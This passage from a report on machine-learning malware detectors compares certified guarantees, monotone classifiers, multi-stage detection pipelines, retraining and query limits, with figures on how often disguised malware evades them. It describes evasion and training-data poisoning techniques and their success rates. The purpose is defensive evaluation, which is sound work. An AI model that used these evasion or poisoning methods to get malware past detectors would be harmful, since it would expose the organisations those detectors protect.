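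Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how much malware is disguised. In one test, an attacker with full knowledge altered every malicious app, and both detectors learned from the altered apps each month. MalSets still scored 0.38, while the unrestricted version fell to between 0.30 and 0.37, depending on how persistent the attacker was. If most malware arrives unaltered, an agency would catch more with the unrestricted version. The agency would also need the separate false positive rate to judge how monotonicity would affect its users.

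The proof does not cover an attacker who removes or hides malicious features. Packing, for example, can remove the evidence that a monotone detector relies on.

### What a certified guarantee covers

A certified guarantee is a proof that no change within a stated set can turn a detector's verdict from malicious to harmless. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, define it in terms of what the attacker can do. Let *M* be the transformations available to the attacker, φ the program that extracts features, *f* the classifier's score and *t* its threshold. The detector is robust if, for every program *P* and every program *P*′ that the attacker can make from it using *M*,

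*f*(φ(*P*)) ≥ *t* implies *f*(φ(*P*′)) ≥ *t*

They prove that a detector is robust in this sense if the attacker can only increase its feature values and its classifier is monotone. The first condition rules out some common features. Suppose 200 of a file's 1,000 bytes have a value that is typical of malware. If the attacker adds 1,000 bytes with other values, the count is still 200 but the proportion falls from 20% to 10%, so padding could fool a monotone classifier that used the proportion. The EMBER feature set includes proportions of this kind, so Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 features that are hard to reduce, such as the number of sections in a file. EMBER has 2,381 features, so a detector with the guarantee uses far less information about each program.

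They also prove that, conversely, any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone classifier working on suitably transformed features. Their framework, ERDALT, tries to learn that transformation from examples of attacks. Suppose an attacker replaces a call to one Windows function with a call to an equivalent one. The count for the first function falls by one, so a monotone classifier that relies on that count could be fooled. ERDALT can learn to add the two counts, so that the replacement leaves the total unchanged.

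ERDALT is provably robust only if the attacker's changes affect the features in a limited number of ways and the training data covers all of those ways. In practice a developer has only a sample of attacks, so Gimenez and colleagues describe the framework as empirically robust, not certified. Even the robustness of the 40 hand-picked features depends on the attacker not having the malware's source code. Someone who rents malware may not have it, but the malware's writer does and can remove an imported function before compiling.

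Another kind of certificate limits the size of the change. Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, make 50 altered copies of a file's features by blanking some groups of features and adding random noise to others. The classifier labels every copy, and the majority decides. A large majority suggests that small changes would not alter the result. From the votes they calculate *p*, a cautious lower estimate of the share of all possible copies that would get the majority label, and then a radius:

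*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here σ is the amount of noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. In their worked example, 90 of 100 copies are labelled malicious, *p* is 0.78 and σ is 0.3, so *R* is about 0.23. The verdict is meant to hold for any file whose features lie within 0.23, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences.

An attacker could easily go further than that. If one of the features is a plain count of imported functions, adding a single function moves the file by at least 1. Gimenez and colleagues object to all guarantees of this type because malware only has to work, and doesn't have to look like the original as a forged photograph does, so its author can change as much of the file as necessary.

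The proof is also doubtful. The formula comes from a theorem about noise added to every feature, but Giri and colleagues add noise to only some features and blank out others. Their measurements are evidence of a limited practical benefit. With noise in 40% of the feature groups, the detection rate was 99.60% with the defence and 84.14% without it. But when they rewrote real programs with a mutation tool and added no noise, the unprotected classifier still caught 99.80%. The defence helped against random changes to a list of features, which an attacker would not normally make. It also requires 50 classifications per file instead of one.

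### Several detectors in sequence

Commercial products usually combine signatures, a static classifier and behavioural analysis. Suppliers keep the details secret, so Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues built their own version for *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026). Its first stage has 236 malware signatures and a list of known harmless files. The second is a boosted-tree classifier that uses EMBER's features. The third runs the program in an emulator, a software imitation of Windows, and a neural network classifies the recorded behaviour.

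In the standard arrangement, a file goes to the emulator unless one of the first two stages blocks it or recognises it as harmless. Files took at least four seconds on average, and legitimate files took longest because they passed through every stage. Emulation alone took about eight seconds per file. An agency that received 20,000 unfamiliar attachments a day, nearly all legitimate, would need about 45 hours of emulation each day, enough to keep two machines running almost continuously.

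The researchers made the system roughly ten times faster by giving the static classifier two thresholds. The system blocked files with very high scores, cleared those with very low scores and sent only the rest to the emulator. The version that needed the fewest resources to train still caught about 96% of ordinary malware at a false positive rate of about 1%.

It was much weaker against disguised malware. Malware that got a very low score from the static classifier never reached the behavioural stage, much as the altered PDF in the Magika experiment never reached the PDF scanner. The behavioural stage had also been trained on only the few thousand files that the static classifier could not classify confidently, and it stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it. The standard arrangement was the most robust overall. With a compromise that used moderate thresholds, the detection rate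 fell by less than ten percentage points on average under attack.

In the standard system, signatures stopped about 75% of disguised files when the attacker didn't know them, because the files still contained recognisable malicious code or the added material matched a rule. When the attacker knew the signatures and avoided them, the figure fell to about 25%. Keeping signatures secret therefore helps, but the secrecy is easily lost, particularly as many products store their signatures on customers' computers.

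Disguised files also slowed the system down, because more of them reached the emulator. An attacker might be able to overload it by sending many such files, though Ponte and colleagues left that for later work. Their attacks targeted only the first two stages, so an attacker who could also disguise a program's behaviour might do better.

### Why a second detector may add little

A second detector helps only with the malware that the first one misses. If the first misses a share *m* of all malicious files, the share that both miss is

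*m* × (the second detector's miss rate on the files that the first missed)

Suppose an agency receives 1,000 malicious files and 100,000 legitimate ones. It has two detectors, each of which catches 90% of malicious files and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones. In the table, the detectors' false positives are independent, but their misses are either independent or mostly on the same files.

| Rule for blocking | Malicious files missed if misses are independent | Malicious files missed if the detectors share 80 of their 100 misses | Legitimate files blocked |
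|---|---|---|---|
| First detector alone | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Either detector raises an alarm | 10 | 80 | 1,990 |
| Both detectors raise an alarm | 190 | 120 | 10 |

If the misses are independent, blocking a file when either detector flags it catches 90 more malicious files but adds 990 false positives, or 11 for each extra catch. If the detectors share 80 misses, the same policy catches only 20 more malicious files, with about 50 added false positives for each. If they miss exactly the same files, it adds the false positives without catching any more malicious files. With ten such detectors and independent false positives, blocking on any alarm would stop 9.6% of legitimate files, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 0.096.

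Attackers can make detectors more likely to miss the same threats, because a disguise that fools one detector may fool another that uses the same features. When REPLICANT trained on a copy with the same design and features as its target, it evaded the target 96.6% of the time. It still succeeded 87.4% of the time against a detector with a different design but the same features, and 78.8% of the time against one with the same design but different features. Changing the features therefore protected better than changing the design, though neither protected well. All these detectors examined code without running it, so they had more in common than an attachment scanner and a network monitor would.

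Before paying for a second product, an agency could run it alongside the current one on the same recent malware, including disguised samples, and count the files that both miss. The agency cannot calculate that number from each product's separate detection rate. If the two products together would produce too many false positives, the agency can block only the files that both flag and send those flagged by just one to an analyst.

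### Retraining and checks on the training data

Retraining helps a detector keep up with new malware but doesn't necessarily make it harder to evade. McFadden and colleagues followed their detectors for three years. To retrain a detector each month, they added the 400 apps it was least sure about, correctly labelled, to its training data. They attacked the detectors with versions of REPLICANT that had learned to evade the original detectors.

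| Approach | F1 score over three years | Evasion with full knowledge | Evasion with verdicts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.27 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Monthly retraining | 0.50 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Adversarial training at the start | 0.30 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training, then ordinary monthly retraining | 0.48 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Adversarial training at the start and every month | 0.49 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

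Ordinary retraining almost doubled the F1 score but barely reduced evasion, and it weakened detectors that had been hardened earlier. Adding newly disguised malware every month preserved both the higher F1 score and the resistance to evasion. The very low evasion rates are optimistic because the attacker did not adapt as the detectors changed. In Herzog and colleagues' test, where the attacker adapted every month, retraining on the altered apps cut evasion of the unrestricted detector from 96.5% to 24.5%, but the attacker still evaded Drebin every time.

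The main burden is labelling. If an expert needs ten minutes per app, labelling 400 apps a month takes about 67 hours. Suppliers can label files automatically instead, but disguised malware can then enter the training data marked as harmless.

Monotone detectors don't solve that problem. An attacker who gets files with malicious features labelled as legitimate in the training data can make the detector ignore those features, and malicious features are the only kind of evidence a monotone detector uses. Signatures can be vulnerable too. Ponte and colleagues kept false positives very low by discarding every signature that matched even one legitimate file in their training data, but under such a rule a single mislabelled file could remove a good signature.

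Checking each new item before training on it, as Nelson and colleagues did with SpamBayes, can miss a focused attack. A supplier can also keep a separate set of files, including disguised malware, whose labels experts have confirmed, and test each new version on it before release. Such a test would have exposed the poisoning that Košťál and Jureček simulated. If a new version does worse than the old one, the supplier can keep the old version in service while it looks for the cause. The delay leaves customers without protection against the newest malware, so the supplier may want to issue signatures for urgent threats in the meantime.

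### Limiting what outsiders can learn

Hiding scores, as Proofpoint's customers could do, slows an attacker, but REPLICANT needed only verdicts. Limiting how many verdicts an attacker can get helps more. When the researchers disguised each app using a copy of the detector and submitted it to the real one once, 43.3% evaded detection, compared with 78.8% when the program could adapt over twenty submissions.

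A supplier can enforce such a limit only if it runs the classifier on its own servers, where it can detect someone submitting many versions of the same file. If the product runs on the customer's computer, an attacker can buy a copy, disconnect the computer from the network and test files without limit. But when the classifier runs on the supplier's servers, the agency must send its files to the supplier and loses the classifier's protection if the connection fails.

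Failure notices to senders reveal verdicts too, so an agency that sends them could limit how often one sender can try again.
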